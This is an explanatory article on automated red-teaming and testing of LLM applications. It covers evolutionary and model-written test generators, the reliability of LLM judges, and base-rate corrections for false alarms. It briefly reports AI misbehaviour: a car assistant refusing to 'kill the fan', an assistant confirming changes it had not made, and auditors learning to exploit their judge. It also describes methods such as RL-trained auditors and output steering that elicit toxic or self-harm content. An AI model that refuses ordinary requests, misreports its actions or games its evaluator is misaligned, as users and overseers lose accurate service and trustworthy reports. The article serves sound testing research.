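An evolutionary search keeps returning to what has worked, so it may find the same weakness many times. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) showed that choosing tests unlike earlier ones can reveal failures with a smaller testing budget and produce more varied outputs. In September 2026, Sorokin and colleagues built a similar idea into STELLAR.

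The new version stores failures in an archive and gives each request an additional score, the distance between its embedding and the closest one in the archive. The search maximizes this distance while minimizing the other scores. It also regularly replaces the least promising requests in the population with new ones. One variant picks the replacements at random, while a greedy variant draws several candidates for each place and picks the one furthest from the archive.

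The study covered five systems and eight models. The new systems were two car-control assistants, one built for research and one a BMW prototype. The paper reports more than a million tests in total, but its other figures suggest about half that. It lists 48 days of testing in two-hour runs, or 576 runs, which at about 900 tests each would be roughly 520,000 tests.

To count the kinds of failure, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them by the similarity of the requests and responses. Coverage is the share of these groups that a method reached. The table gives averages over three models for each navigation assistant:

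| Method | Failures per run, Yelp assistant | Coverage | Failures per run, BMW assistant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original STELLAR | 136 | 75% | 196 | 94% |
| With diversity, random replacements | 89 | 84% | 143 | 98% |
| With diversity, greedy replacements | 91 | 86% | 147 | 99% |
| Combinatorial | 48 | 85% | 122 | 94% |
| Random | 50 | 82% | 125 | 94% |

Rewarding variety reduced the number of failures found on these assistants by between a quarter and a third and raised coverage by 4 to 11 percentage points. The greedy variant covered an average of 78% of the groups across all five systems, compared with 72% for the original STELLAR. Random search also covered 78%, but usually found far fewer failures.

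These coverage figures compare samples of equal size. If the original search found 200 failures and the new version found 50, the researchers would draw 50 from each before counting the groups. This is a fair way to compare how varied the failures are, but a developer who runs the original search gets all 200, and the other 150 may well include kinds that the sample missed. The results therefore show that the new version's failures are less repetitive, but not that a full run of it finds more kinds of failure than a full run of the original.

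The follow-up also suggests that an advantage for guided search on a research system may not carry over to commercial ones. The original STELLAR found 2.7 times as many failures as random search on the Yelp assistant, but only 1.6 times as many on BMW's navigation assistant. On BMW's car-control prototype, guided search had a statistically significant advantage with only one of the three models.

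### How many of the failures are real

A reported failure may be a mistake by the judge, or the request may be faulty. To check the judge, Sorokin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 30 requests with replies of varying quality, and ten people at BMW rated each reply, which gave 300 annotations. The raters agreed fairly well on relevance (0.62) and follow-up (0.69), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less on directness (0.43), which matters because a reply can count as a failure just for being long-winded.

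GPT-4o-mini's own verdicts had an F1 score of 0.71 against the majority of the raters. F1 combines precision P, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall R, the share of real failures that the judge reports:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If precision and recall are equal, 29% of the reported failures are false alarms and the judge misses 29% of the real ones. But a judge that catches every real failure would also score 0.71 if its precision were only 55%, meaning almost half of its reports were false. The best model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.76, but the researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it was faster and cheaper. With only 30 replies, the 0.05 gap between the two models could easily be chance, even though having ten raters makes the verdict on each reply more reliable.

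The effect on STELLAR's results could go either way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula that connects the true rate to the one a judge reports. In terms of failures, it is

reported rate = θs + (1 − θ)a,

where θ is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and a is the share of good replies that it wrongly fails. Take a judge with s = 80% and a = 10%. If 10% of random requests really fail, the judge reports 17%, and if 30% of guided requests really fail, it reports 31%. The guided search is three times as good as random search but looks only 1.8 times as good. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both sets of replies. A guided search also breeds from the judge's errors, as ARCA did when it fooled the toxicity classifier, and that would make STELLAR look better than it is.

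The venue score avoids this problem because a program computes it, but it depends on the request matching the feature vector. If the vector includes a rating of 4.5 and the language model leaves the rating out of the request, the assistant loses points for missing a requirement it was never given. Two experts reviewed 50 generated requests and found 93.5% of them valid on average. If the other 6.5% always counted as failures, they would make up 27% of the failures at a failure ratio of 24%, and 17% at a ratio of 39%. The true share is probably lower, because the assistant can respond well to a faulty request. But faulty requests tend to score badly, so the search may produce a higher proportion of them than the experts found.

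A natural-looking input can still be a faulty test. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had people check altered images that image classifiers had apparently mislabelled. One tool altered photographs of the digit 5 taken from house numbers. People could read a number in 90% of the altered images, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so most of the classifier's apparent errors were not real.

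Some of the examples in Sorokin and colleagues' follow-up raise similar doubts. The researchers list six types of failure in BMW's car-control prototype, and a BMW expert considered all of them realistic. Several are plainly faults. The assistant ignored parts of longer requests, confirmed changes that it had not made, and refused to "kill the fan", probably because it took the wording as a threat. Other examples are less clear:

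- A driver asks to "turn the headlights", without "on" or "off", and the assistant leaves them off. The lights were off already, so "on" is the likelier meaning, but the request lacks the one word that would settle it.
- A driver asks to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asks whether to set it to 25°C. The researchers count this as an unnecessary question, but a drop of 25 degrees would be absurd, and many people would have checked too.
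- The assistant closes the windows and turns off the headlights, supposedly without a request. The same reply, word for word, appears under another type of failure, where the driver has complained that the windows are wide open and the headlights are blaring. The shorter request may simply be a cut version of the longer one.

A search can avoid damaging inputs by keeping them close to the originals. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung et al., 2026) uses the same NSGA-II algorithm as STELLAR, but its two objectives are a large drop in the model's performance and a close resemblance between the altered and original inputs. The resemblance objective discourages the search from lowering performance by making the text unreadable. It would help less in the headlights example, because removing the word "on" hardly changes the sentence's resemblance to the original.

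Human review gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline, a bank, a shop and a phone company. After another model had removed tests it classified as invalid, an expert reviewed all 33 remaining cases in which the judge had reported a failure, and confirmed a fault in only 18. These were 12 of the 15 cases from tests generated by AdaT² and 6 of the 18 from tests generated by an earlier method, AgentEval. The expert was one of the paper's authors and knew which method had generated each test, and the agents and judge were different from STELLAR's. Even so, the result suggests that false alarms can be a large share of reported failures, and that the share depends heavily on how a method generates its tests.

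Lin and colleagues designed AdaT²'s search around this problem. It starts from rules that the agent has stated in conversation, such as a requirement that all flights in a booking have the same cabin class, and varies them with instructions such as "leave out a required detail". Unlike STELLAR, it favours instructions whose tests the agent passes, because a pass suggests that the test's expectations were correct. This could steer the search away from real faults, but 10 of the 12 confirmed faults came from tests chosen this way.

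### Why a count of failures is a poor measure

BMW also supported a 2026 competition in which four tools looked for questions that would make a car-manual assistant leave out a relevant safety warning. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports that CRISP, which builds its questions from ready-made phrases, found the most failures (898) but came last. It had the lowest failure rate of the four, so it must have run far more tests than the others in the same two hours.

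The organisers ranked the tools by the average of three measures: the share of the manual's warnings that the assistant ignored at least once, the share of tests that failed, and the coverage of groups of similar failures. CRISP scored 0.44, below the 0.51 of a baseline that picked warnings at random and had a language model write the questions. The winner, ATLAS, scored 0.59. It prioritised warnings it had not yet explored, and it added fillers such as "um" to its questions.

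If a hundred questions all get answers that omit the same warning about child seats, they count as a hundred failures but give a developer one thing to fix. Counting failures also gives trivial and serious ones the same weight. In STELLAR's navigation study, a wordy reply, a wrong restaurant and a call that never reached the assistant each counted as one failure. The total depends on the failure threshold and on how faulty the application was before the search.

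Coverage is a better measure, but it depends on how the researchers group the failures, and the similarity of two texts doesn't reliably show whether they fail for the same reason. In Sorokin and colleagues' follow-up, every method covered about 95% of the groups on BMW's car-control prototype, so coverage hardly distinguished the methods.

Another option is to plant known faults in the application and see how many the tests detect. Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies each of the airline and shop agents by rewriting one policy rule in each copy. AdaT²'s tests detected all eight faults in the airline agent and four of the eight in the shop agent. AgentEval's tests detected five in the airline agent and two in the shop agent, though it had fewer than a third as many tests. On the original agents, AdaT²'s tests had revealed one confirmed fault in the airline agent and nine in the shop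 agent. Judging the tests by those counts would have ranked the airline tests far below the shop tests, even though they detected more of the planted faults.

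## Letting a language model write the tests: CALM and BLOOM-WILT

In STELLAR, a language model words each request, but the evolutionary search determines what it asks for. A language model can do both, which makes it the proposer, the part of the search that produces new candidates. The judge gives worse responses higher scores, and the search can use these scores to train the model, adjusting its weights so that requests like the highest-scoring ones become more likely. Alternatively, the search can leave the weights unchanged and show the model its earlier requests, the responses and the scores before it writes the next request.

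### The first model-written tests

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller model judged whether the replies were offensive. The researchers wanted questions in ordinary language because the nonsense strings that gradient searches often find are unlike what users type.

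Gopher wrote half a million questions without any feedback, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Showing it some of these successful questions raised the rate and kept the questions about as varied. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn higher scores, raised the rate to over 40%, mostly because the model kept writing variations on one question. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions it wrote.

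Training rewards the proposer for concentrating on the kind of request that fails most often. Suppose three kinds of request make the restaurant assistant fail 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. A proposer that divides its requests evenly between them has an average failure rate of 85%, while one that writes only the first kind reaches 90%. Training therefore pushes the proposer towards the first kind, and the developer never learns about the other two weaknesses.

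*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a reward for novelty, which is higher when a test shares few word sequences with earlier tests and differs from them in meaning. In the example, suppose each request also earns 0.3 × (1 − s), where s is the share of requests of its kind. The even split now earns 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05 on average, while writing only the first kind still earns 0.9. Against models trained to follow instructions, the method found more failures, and more varied ones, than plain reinforcement learning. Just making the proposer more random helped little.

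### CALM: a reward for unusual tokens

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, rewarded novelty in single tokens instead of whole tests. Their auditor, the model that writes the tests, learns to maximise

J_A + λ_I J_I − λ_KL J_KL.

Here J_A is the average score from the judge and J_I is the novelty reward. J_KL measures how far the auditor has drifted from the original model, and penalising it helps keep the text natural. The weights λ_I and λ_KL set how much novelty and drift count.

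The novelty bonus for a token s is

R(s) = 1/√(P(s) × ρ(s)),

where P(s) is how often the current auditor uses the token and ρ(s) is how often it and its earlier versions have used it. A token that makes up 4% of current output and 1% of past output gets a bonus of 50. One that makes up 0.01% and 0.04% gets 5,000.

These frequencies are hard to estimate directly, so CALM uses small neural networks. One network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network for the tokens the auditor has used, so its error is small for familiar tokens and large for unfamiliar ones. A second network does the same but starts over after each batch, so it reflects only recent use. The bonus is the product of the two errors.

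Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2 as the auditor and trained only its last two blocks of layers. The targets were GPT-2 itself, Dolly 2 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both tasks came from ARCA: getting a model to name particular US senators, and getting it to write toxic text about them after a non-toxic prompt. They compared CALM with plain reinforcement learning and, on the second task, with Hong and colleagues' method.

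On the naming task, CALM and plain reinforcement learning both learned to elicit the names, and CALM's results varied less. On the toxicity task, CALM did best on all four models, beating the other methods by more than 35% on GPT-2 and 50% on Llama 3. Against Llama 3, it succeeded about half the time after 10,000 queries and over 80% of the time after 15,000. Hong and colleagues' novelty reward made plain reinforcement learning worse on this task, so a search's success depends partly on how it measures novelty.

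The success rates are better evidence about the auditor than about the target models. Zheng and colleagues judged toxicity with a list of forbidden words, because a search can fool a neural classifier, as ARCA's search did. But a prompt can avoid every word on the list and still lead directly to a toxic reply. In the published examples, the auditor wrote half-sentences that already mentioned accusations or convictions, and the target model completed them. In one success on the naming task, the target repeated a surname from the prompt, a shortcut that ARCA's rule against shared tokens would have blocked. Another prompt contained a long nonsense word, which is a risk of rewarding unusual tokens.

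### New wording and new failures

A proposer can also write very different requests that all reveal the same fault. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its reward on which rules the target broke. Its auditor plays a customer of a flight-booking assistant with 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. The auditor gets full credit, weighted by severity, the first time the assistant breaks a rule in a conversation, half the second time, and none after that. The reward also favours rules that seldom come up and messages a customer might plausibly write.

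In 50 test conversations, a fixed set of scripts found violations of one rule, and an untrained auditor with 30 billion weights found violations of seven. The best of the trained auditors, with only 4 billion weights, found violations of 12. In a later comparison, an auditor trained with a general reward for variety found the most violations, but of only seven rules. The same training method covered nine rules when it gave credit for each rule.

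One auditor also learned to exploit its judge. A language model judged four of the rules, and its verdicts matched human labels in only 39.6% of 208 cases. During training, the judge's reports that the assistant had failed to ask for confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked this rule directly confirmed none of them. Rescoring the conversations without the language-model judge lowered the best auditors' total only from 12 rules to 11, though the false reports would have made a count of violations useless.

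### Revising instead of training

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of finding categories of request that lead a model to break a principle, such as not claiming to have human experiences. The first uses reinforcement learning to train a proposer to write better categories. In the second, a language model reads the five highest-scoring requests so far and describes what they have in common, and the search then tries new requests based on all or part of that description.

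With 102,400 queries each, the trained proposer and the revising proposer both beat random sampling in all 12 combinations of four models and three principles. The trained proposer found the higher-scoring category in seven combinations and the revising proposer in five, often by a small margin. The revising proposer needed far fewer queries to find good categories, so it is the better choice when queries are limited.

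*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) also used a revising proposer. It built on BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool that starts from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model works out what the behaviour involves, invents scenarios in which it might occur, plays the user in each one, and scores the conversations from 0 to 10. The behaviours tested included a harmless one that ChatGPT once showed, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations.

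BLOOM does not learn from its scores, so WILT adds two kinds of search. In the first, which works on the input, the auditor repeats each scenario several times. Before each new attempt, it reads recent conversations and their scores and revises its strategy.

The second changes how the target model chooses its words. At each token, WILT calculates the target's normal probabilities and the probabilities it would give if told to show the behaviour, then favours tokens that are likely in both cases. Suppose a reply about browning bread has reached "like a busy", and these invented figures apply:

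| Next word | Normal probability | Probability if told to mention goblins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 30% | 5% | 0.015 |
| village | 10% | 40% | 0.04 |
| goblin | 0.001% | 50% | 0.000005 |

The steered model would most often write "village", which sounds natural and still allows goblins to appear later. It would hardly ever write "goblin" at this point. WILT also excludes tokens whose normal probability is below a set minimum.

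Skapars and Manino tested four models with about 3 to 5 billion weights on eight behaviours. They compared WILT with a baseline that used about the same computing time, which was BLOOM with the best of eight attempts at each scenario. WILT got a higher average score in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. On three behaviours, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama 3.2 3B with the baseline, but the two looked equally unsafe with WILT.

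The table shows how much each part contributed when the behaviour was encouraging self-harm and the target was Qwen3.5-4B. The probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the unsteered model gives to the tokens of the reply.

| Method | Average score, as a percentage | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, best of eight | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| BEAST, token search on the input | 31.7% | 28.0% |
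| FLRT, token search on the input | 33.5% | 25.8% |
| Revised strategy only | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Steered output only | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT (both) | 100.0% | 40.0% |

Most of the improvement came from steering the output, so it doesn't show that the auditor had learned to write much better tests. Steering also changes what counts as a finding, because the bad response comes from a steered copy of the model and not, as in an ordinary search, from the application itself. The developer then has to work out how likely the original model is to respond the same way.

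### Will users meet the failure?

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, distinguish between the inputs that lead to bad outputs and the range of outputs that a model may give to one input. For N requests, the expected number of failures is

N × Σ q(x)p(x),

where q(x) is the share of requests that are x, and p(x) is the probability that the application fails on x. If an assistant gets a million requests a day, 1% are of a certain kind and one in a thousand of those fails, it will fail on that kind about ten times a day.

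Small probabilities of failure add up over many requests, as Jones and colleagues note in their work on forecasting rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When it always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

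Searching for categories makes q easier to estimate. For example, Rahn and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 would reminisce about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. Many people might ask for such an essay, and the failure does not depend on the exact words. Other categories they found are much narrower, such as requests in Chinese for a detailed timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. A developer would need to look at real traffic to see how common those categories are.

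BLOOM-WILT measures the probability of the output. From the attempts at each scenario, Skapars and Manino chose, where possible, replies whose average probability per token was at least as high as the baseline's. This rules out replies that are improbable throughout under the original model. It does not show how often the behaviour occurs, because one unlikely token barely changes the average. If every token in a 250-token reply has a probability of 40% and one token's probability drops to 0.1%, the geometric mean only falls to 39%. Yet if every bad reply needs that token at that point, the behaviour will occur in at most one reply in a thousand.

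They counted how many ordinary replies it took before the best one scored as high, on average, as a single steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The highest number was for encouraging self-harm on Qwen3.5-4B, even though steering had raised the probability per token in the main test of that behaviour.

Angell and colleagues' method can turn steered replies into an estimate of p. It draws k replies from a steered model and calculates

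p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

where h(yᵢ) is 1 if reply yᵢ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the reply's probabilities under the original and steered models. Suppose half of the steered replies mention goblins, and these are on average 1/5,000 as probable under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one reply in 10,000. In their tests, this gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to a whole category.

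### Compared with searching token by token

Tests written by a language model are usually easier to read than those found by token search. Skapars and Manino chose BEAST and FLRT as the token searches closest to natural language, but the inputs these searches produced were still visibly different from what users write. Language models also need some guidance to write realistic messages. Mishra and colleagues' auditor wrote long messages that read like reports before they added a reward for plausible messages.

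A proposer that uses only replies can work with black-box access, but steering the output requires the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

The time needed depends on how the proposer learns. CALM's 15,000 queries would take about 21 hours at five seconds each, and Rahn and colleagues' full budget would take almost six days. Once trained, a proposer can write more tests with little extra computing time. BLOOM needs no training, and its 800 baseline conversations took about 50 minutes on two graphics processors. With similar computing time, both token searches did worse than taking the best of BLOOM's eight attempts. Both searches ran without gradients, so the comparison does not show how a white-box search would have done.

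A model-written search can miss failures caused by inputs the proposer is unlikely to write. Perez and colleagues warn that a proposer's biases make some topics and groups of people rarer in its tests, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. Rahn and colleagues trained their generators on 1.4 million public requests, which should bring the tests closer to real use, although a car company's customers may make different requests. A token search can find combinations of symbols that a language model would almost never produce.

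The proposer may also fail to take the conversation far enough. In PROBE, more than 90% of the assistant's actions were flight searches. None of the three trained auditors ever got it to cancel a booking, so their tests could not show how it would handle a cancellation.

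## The judge as objective: Haize Labs and its bank tests

A search can find only the failures its judge flags, and the false reports in PROBE show that a judge can also flag behaviour that isn't a failure. The judge is therefore central to the work of Haize Labs, Tang's company, which sells this kind of search to banks. Tang described two bank projects in his 2025 talk, and the results below come from the company itself.

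### Two banks

Tang says one customer was the largest bank in Hungary. Its assistant did loan calculations for customers and had to follow an 18-line code of conduct. Haize Labs ran a guided adversarial search against the assistant. Tang says the search found "a ton of" successful manipulations and corner cases that the code of conduct had not anticipated. The bank fixed the problems and released the assistant.

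A judge that checks only the code of conduct can miss the corner cases. Suppose the code doesn't mention currencies, and a customer gives a monthly income of 2,000 euros. If the assistant reads this as 2,000 forints, worth a few euros, its answer will be useless, but the judge will pass it and the search will move on to other inputs. The tests did find problems outside the code, so either the judge had broader instructions or people read the responses, but Tang doesn't say which.

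The other customer, a Fortune 500 bank, wanted voice agents to call people about their debts. Haize Labs varied the sound as well as the words, adding background noise and static and changing the frequencies. Noise volume varies continuously, so this part of the search isn't discrete. Tang reports the bank's estimate that the platform did in five minutes what had taken the bank's staff about three months. AI Engineer points out that this doesn't establish that the platform and the staff ran equivalent tests.

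Tang doesn't say how many tests were run at either bank, how many failures they found, or how many of those a person confirmed. He also gives no comparison with random requests, so it is unclear what the guided search contributed. He doesn't mention searching again after the Hungarian bank's repairs, which would have been the most useful result. A repair can leave most of a weakness in place, as retraining did with HotFlip's news classifier. The release shows that the bank was satisfied, but a second search that found little would have been much better evidence that the repairs worked.

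### Unstable verdicts

Tang calls model judges "extremely biased, extremely fickle". He says they give made-up reasons for their verdicts, apply clear criteria inconsistently, and use a different standard for a 5 out of 5 than a person would. Their verdicts may also change if someone reorders the answers or rewords the instructions. Researchers have since measured several of these faults.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions. Yorke then reran the comparison with the same answers, instructions and judge version, at temperature zero. The result changed on 21.2% of the questions, for example from a win for one model to a tie. The overall score moved by only about one point, because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

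That may be good enough for comparing two models, but a search acts on individual verdicts. Suppose the judge has a one-in-ten chance of giving an acceptable response 2 out of 5, which counts as a failure. Among 50 acceptable responses, about five will look like failures, and an evolutionary search will create new requests from the ones that led to them. If the judge scores those five again and its errors are independent, on average fewer than one will fail a second time.

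This matters most for borderline cases. In Yorke's experiment, 43.4% of tied results changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of the clearest wins and losses. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs of answers ten times each, also at temperature zero. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the 50 pairs, and its verdicts varied only on the other ten.

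When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of the results changed, about seven percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. Asking for a verdict without reasoning and dropping some other instructions changed 41.6%, mostly because the judge then returned a tie on 43.5% of questions instead of 18.5%. The results also became much more repeatable, with only 5.6% changing on a rerun, but a judge that returns so many ties doesn't help a developer much.

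A judge can give the same wrong score every time, so repeatability is a poor substitute for accuracy, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures the two separately. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges often fell short of the usual standards for repeatability, though newer and larger models did better. The judges in all these studies are older than today's leading models, which may be more consistent.

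### Order and scale

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges favour the first of two answers, and averaging repeated verdicts doesn't remove this preference if the order stays the same. Yorke used the usual remedy, showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time but with other judges only 76% of the time, so the choice of judge can affect a verdict more than chance does.

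A search that scores one response at a time avoids the problem of answer order, but it depends on the judge's scale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score two answers separately and then compare them directly. Judges often gave the higher score to the answer that lost the direct comparison. The paper suggests this is because their internal scale is poorly calibrated. If the failure oracle counts every score of 2 or below as a failure, the number of failures depends partly on the judge's calibration.

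### Verdict: more computation per judgment

Haize Labs tries to improve judges by spending more computation on each judgment. Kalra and Tang (2025), in *Verdict*, describe an open-source library for building a judge out of several model calls. Suppose the question is whether a loan assistant made it clear that a monthly payment was only an estimate. A developer could combine these methods:

- In a debate, one model argues that the reply was clear and another that it was misleading. After a few rounds, a third model reads the arguments and decides.
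- In self-checking, a judge gives a verdict with reasons, and a second call checks whether the reasons hold up.
- An ensemble collects several verdicts, from one model or different ones, and combines them by a rule such as the average.
- With separate checks, which Tang calls a "rubric fan-out", one call lists criteria for this particular reply, others check each criterion and then their own reasoning, and a last step combines the results.

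The library can also get a finer score out of a single call. A judge that answers on a scale from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number, and Verdict can take the weighted average,

score = Σ k × p(k).

If a reply has a 90% probability of getting a 4 and a 10% probability of getting a 3, its average score is 3.9. If another has a 55% probability of getting a 4 and a 45% probability of getting a 3, its average is 3.55. The judge would most likely print "4" for both, and a guided search could not use those equal scores to choose between them, but the averages show that the second reply is weaker. This works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

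A judge made of separate checks needs a careful rule for combining their results. If each of the 18 lines in the Hungarian bank's code were one rule, and each check wrongly failed 5% of good replies, a good reply would have a 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, chance of passing every check, assuming independent errors. A judge that reported a failure whenever any check failed would therefore flag about 60% of good replies. To keep that figure at 5%, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.3% of good replies. Checking the reasoning behind each result is one way to reduce these errors.

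Tang says that a voice-agent company used separate checks to score its calls and saw a 38% increase in agreement with human verdicts. He says the comparison was with the company's internal staff, but AI Engineer found that a Haize Labs case study compares Verdict with an earlier GPT-4o judge. It is also unclear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If agreement started at 50%, a relative increase would raise it to 69%, and an increase of 38 percentage points would raise it to 88%.

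### What the talk claimed and what the paper reports

Tang's main evidence for Verdict was ExpertQA, a test in which judges decide whether answers to experts' questions are factually correct. He said that a Verdict judge built on GPT-4o-mini beat o1, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models, at less than a third of the cost and in less than a third of the time. The paper's results don't support this:

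| Judge | Accuracy on ExpertQA |
|---|---|
| Verdict with GPT-4o | 79.17% |
| o1 | 69.91% |
| Verdict with GPT-4o-mini | 67.72% |
| GPT-4o alone | 64.67% |
| o3-mini | 63.88% |

The version that beat o1 used GPT-4o, the larger and more expensive model. Kalra and Tang say that a Verdict judge beat o1 at a fraction of the cost, and the margin they give matches that of the GPT-4o version. The cheaper version scored about two points below o1. The tested judge consisted of three judges, each followed by a call that checked its reasoning, and it took the highest of the three results. It did not use debate, although Tang had said it did.

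GPT-4o gained 14.5 points from this arrangement, a large improvement for six calls instead of one. But Kalra and Tang took the other judges' results from a public leaderboard, so differences in instructions may account for some of the gain. The table has no result for GPT-4o-mini on its own, so it can't show how much the extra calls helped the cheaper model.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively correct response from a pair, adding arguments for and against each response raised GPT-4o's score from 56.57% to 63.55%. Guessing would score 50%, and o1-preview scored 75.43%. On XSTest, which tests whether a judge can tell safe requests from unsafe ones that look similar, Verdict scored 96.44% and both o1 and GPT-4o scored 96.00%, a difference of two prompts out of 450.

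### A small trained judge

Haize Labs has also trained its own judges, using an idea from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The judge first writes criteria for each response and then criticises the response against them. For a question about repaying a loan early, the criteria might include mentioning any fee. Haize Labs trained the judges with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each example, the model writes several judgments, and training makes those with a higher reward than the group's average more likely.

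The result, j1-micro, has only 1.7 billion weights but scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. Tang compared this with about 80% for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini and 77% for Llama 3 70B. The score is impressive for such a small model, but j1-micro still chose the wrong response in nearly one pair in five. The score also gives little indication of how many false alarms the model would raise when judging a bank's replies one at a time. Tang said that a version with 600 million weights scored similarly, but according to AI Engineer, Haize Labs' repository lists it at 62.35%.

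A separate project with almost the same name, *J1*, used reinforcement learning to train judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight judge beat o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks, so the approach also works for larger models.

### Why most reports can be false

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false reports if failures are rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's responses are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it would give these results:

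| | Bad responses | Good responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are right. The judge rarely flags a good response, but there are 49 times as many good responses as bad ones. A developer who took the flags at face value would think 6.7% of responses were bad, more than three times the true rate.

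Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the total. If the judge flags a share s of bad responses and a share a of good ones, the estimated failure rate is

(reported rate − a)/(s − a) = (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02,

which recovers the true 2%. The tester has to estimate s and a by having people label some of the responses, and small errors in a matter a great deal when failures are rare. By the paper's formula for the uncertainty, estimating a from 100 good responses would give a margin of about five percentage points either way. The true failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 7%. With 1,000 good responses, the margin would still be more than two points.

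The correction estimates how many responses are bad but doesn't identify which ones. Changes to the judge can also look like changes to the application. Eve's *the eval harness behind our voice agent*, an account of how one company tests its phone agent, reports that half of the first apparent gain in quality came from removing the judge's false alarms. A bank that improved its judge while repairing its assistant could likewise mistake a drop in false alarms for a better assistant.

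### Searching for the judge's mistakes

These figures assume that the judge errs equally often on every kind of good response. Its error rate will be higher on some kinds than others, and a search can concentrate on those. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 40% of good replies to requests full of slang, perhaps because the replies copy the slang, while only 2% of the replies are really bad. Out of 1,000 such requests, it will still flag 18 bad responses, but also 392 good ones. The search now reports 410 failures instead of 67. Only 4% of those 410 are real, but the higher count will lead the search to keep generating requests full of slang.

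If the search instead finds a kind of request where 30% of responses are bad, and the judge is as accurate as before, 270 of its 305 flags (89%) will be right. The judge's score alone can't distinguish these two searches, and the misleading one would look more successful. ARCA's search went wrong in this way when it fooled a toxicity classifier.

Tang lists DSPy, an open-source tool for tuning prompts, among the ways to run a search. A developer gives DSPy a program that calls a language model, some example inputs and a measure of success, which can be a Verdict judge. DSPy tries different instructions and worked examples in the prompt and keeps the versions that score best. To improve a restaurant assistant, DSPy would tune the assistant's prompt to raise the judge's score. To test the assistant, DSPy would tune the prompt of the model that writes the drivers' requests to lower that score.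 In both cases, the judge's mistakes affect which prompts DSPy keeps. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that sound confident, the tuned assistant may sound more confident without finding better restaurants.

A search can also appear to succeed because of false alarms alone if it makes enough attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good responses at random, the chance of at least one flag among 100 good responses is 99.4%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in tests of whether models can be made to write harmful text. People checked thousands of responses that a judge had flagged and found that many were harmless. In one comparison, a method that relies on many attempts looked the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour before concluding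 that the model has failed.

The paper also reports that four specialised safety judges did little better than chance on these responses. They would do better on ordinary traffic, because the researchers used only responses that another judge had already flagged. But a search would report the same kind of responses, so the finding is still a reason for caution about a search's results.

### A second judge and human review

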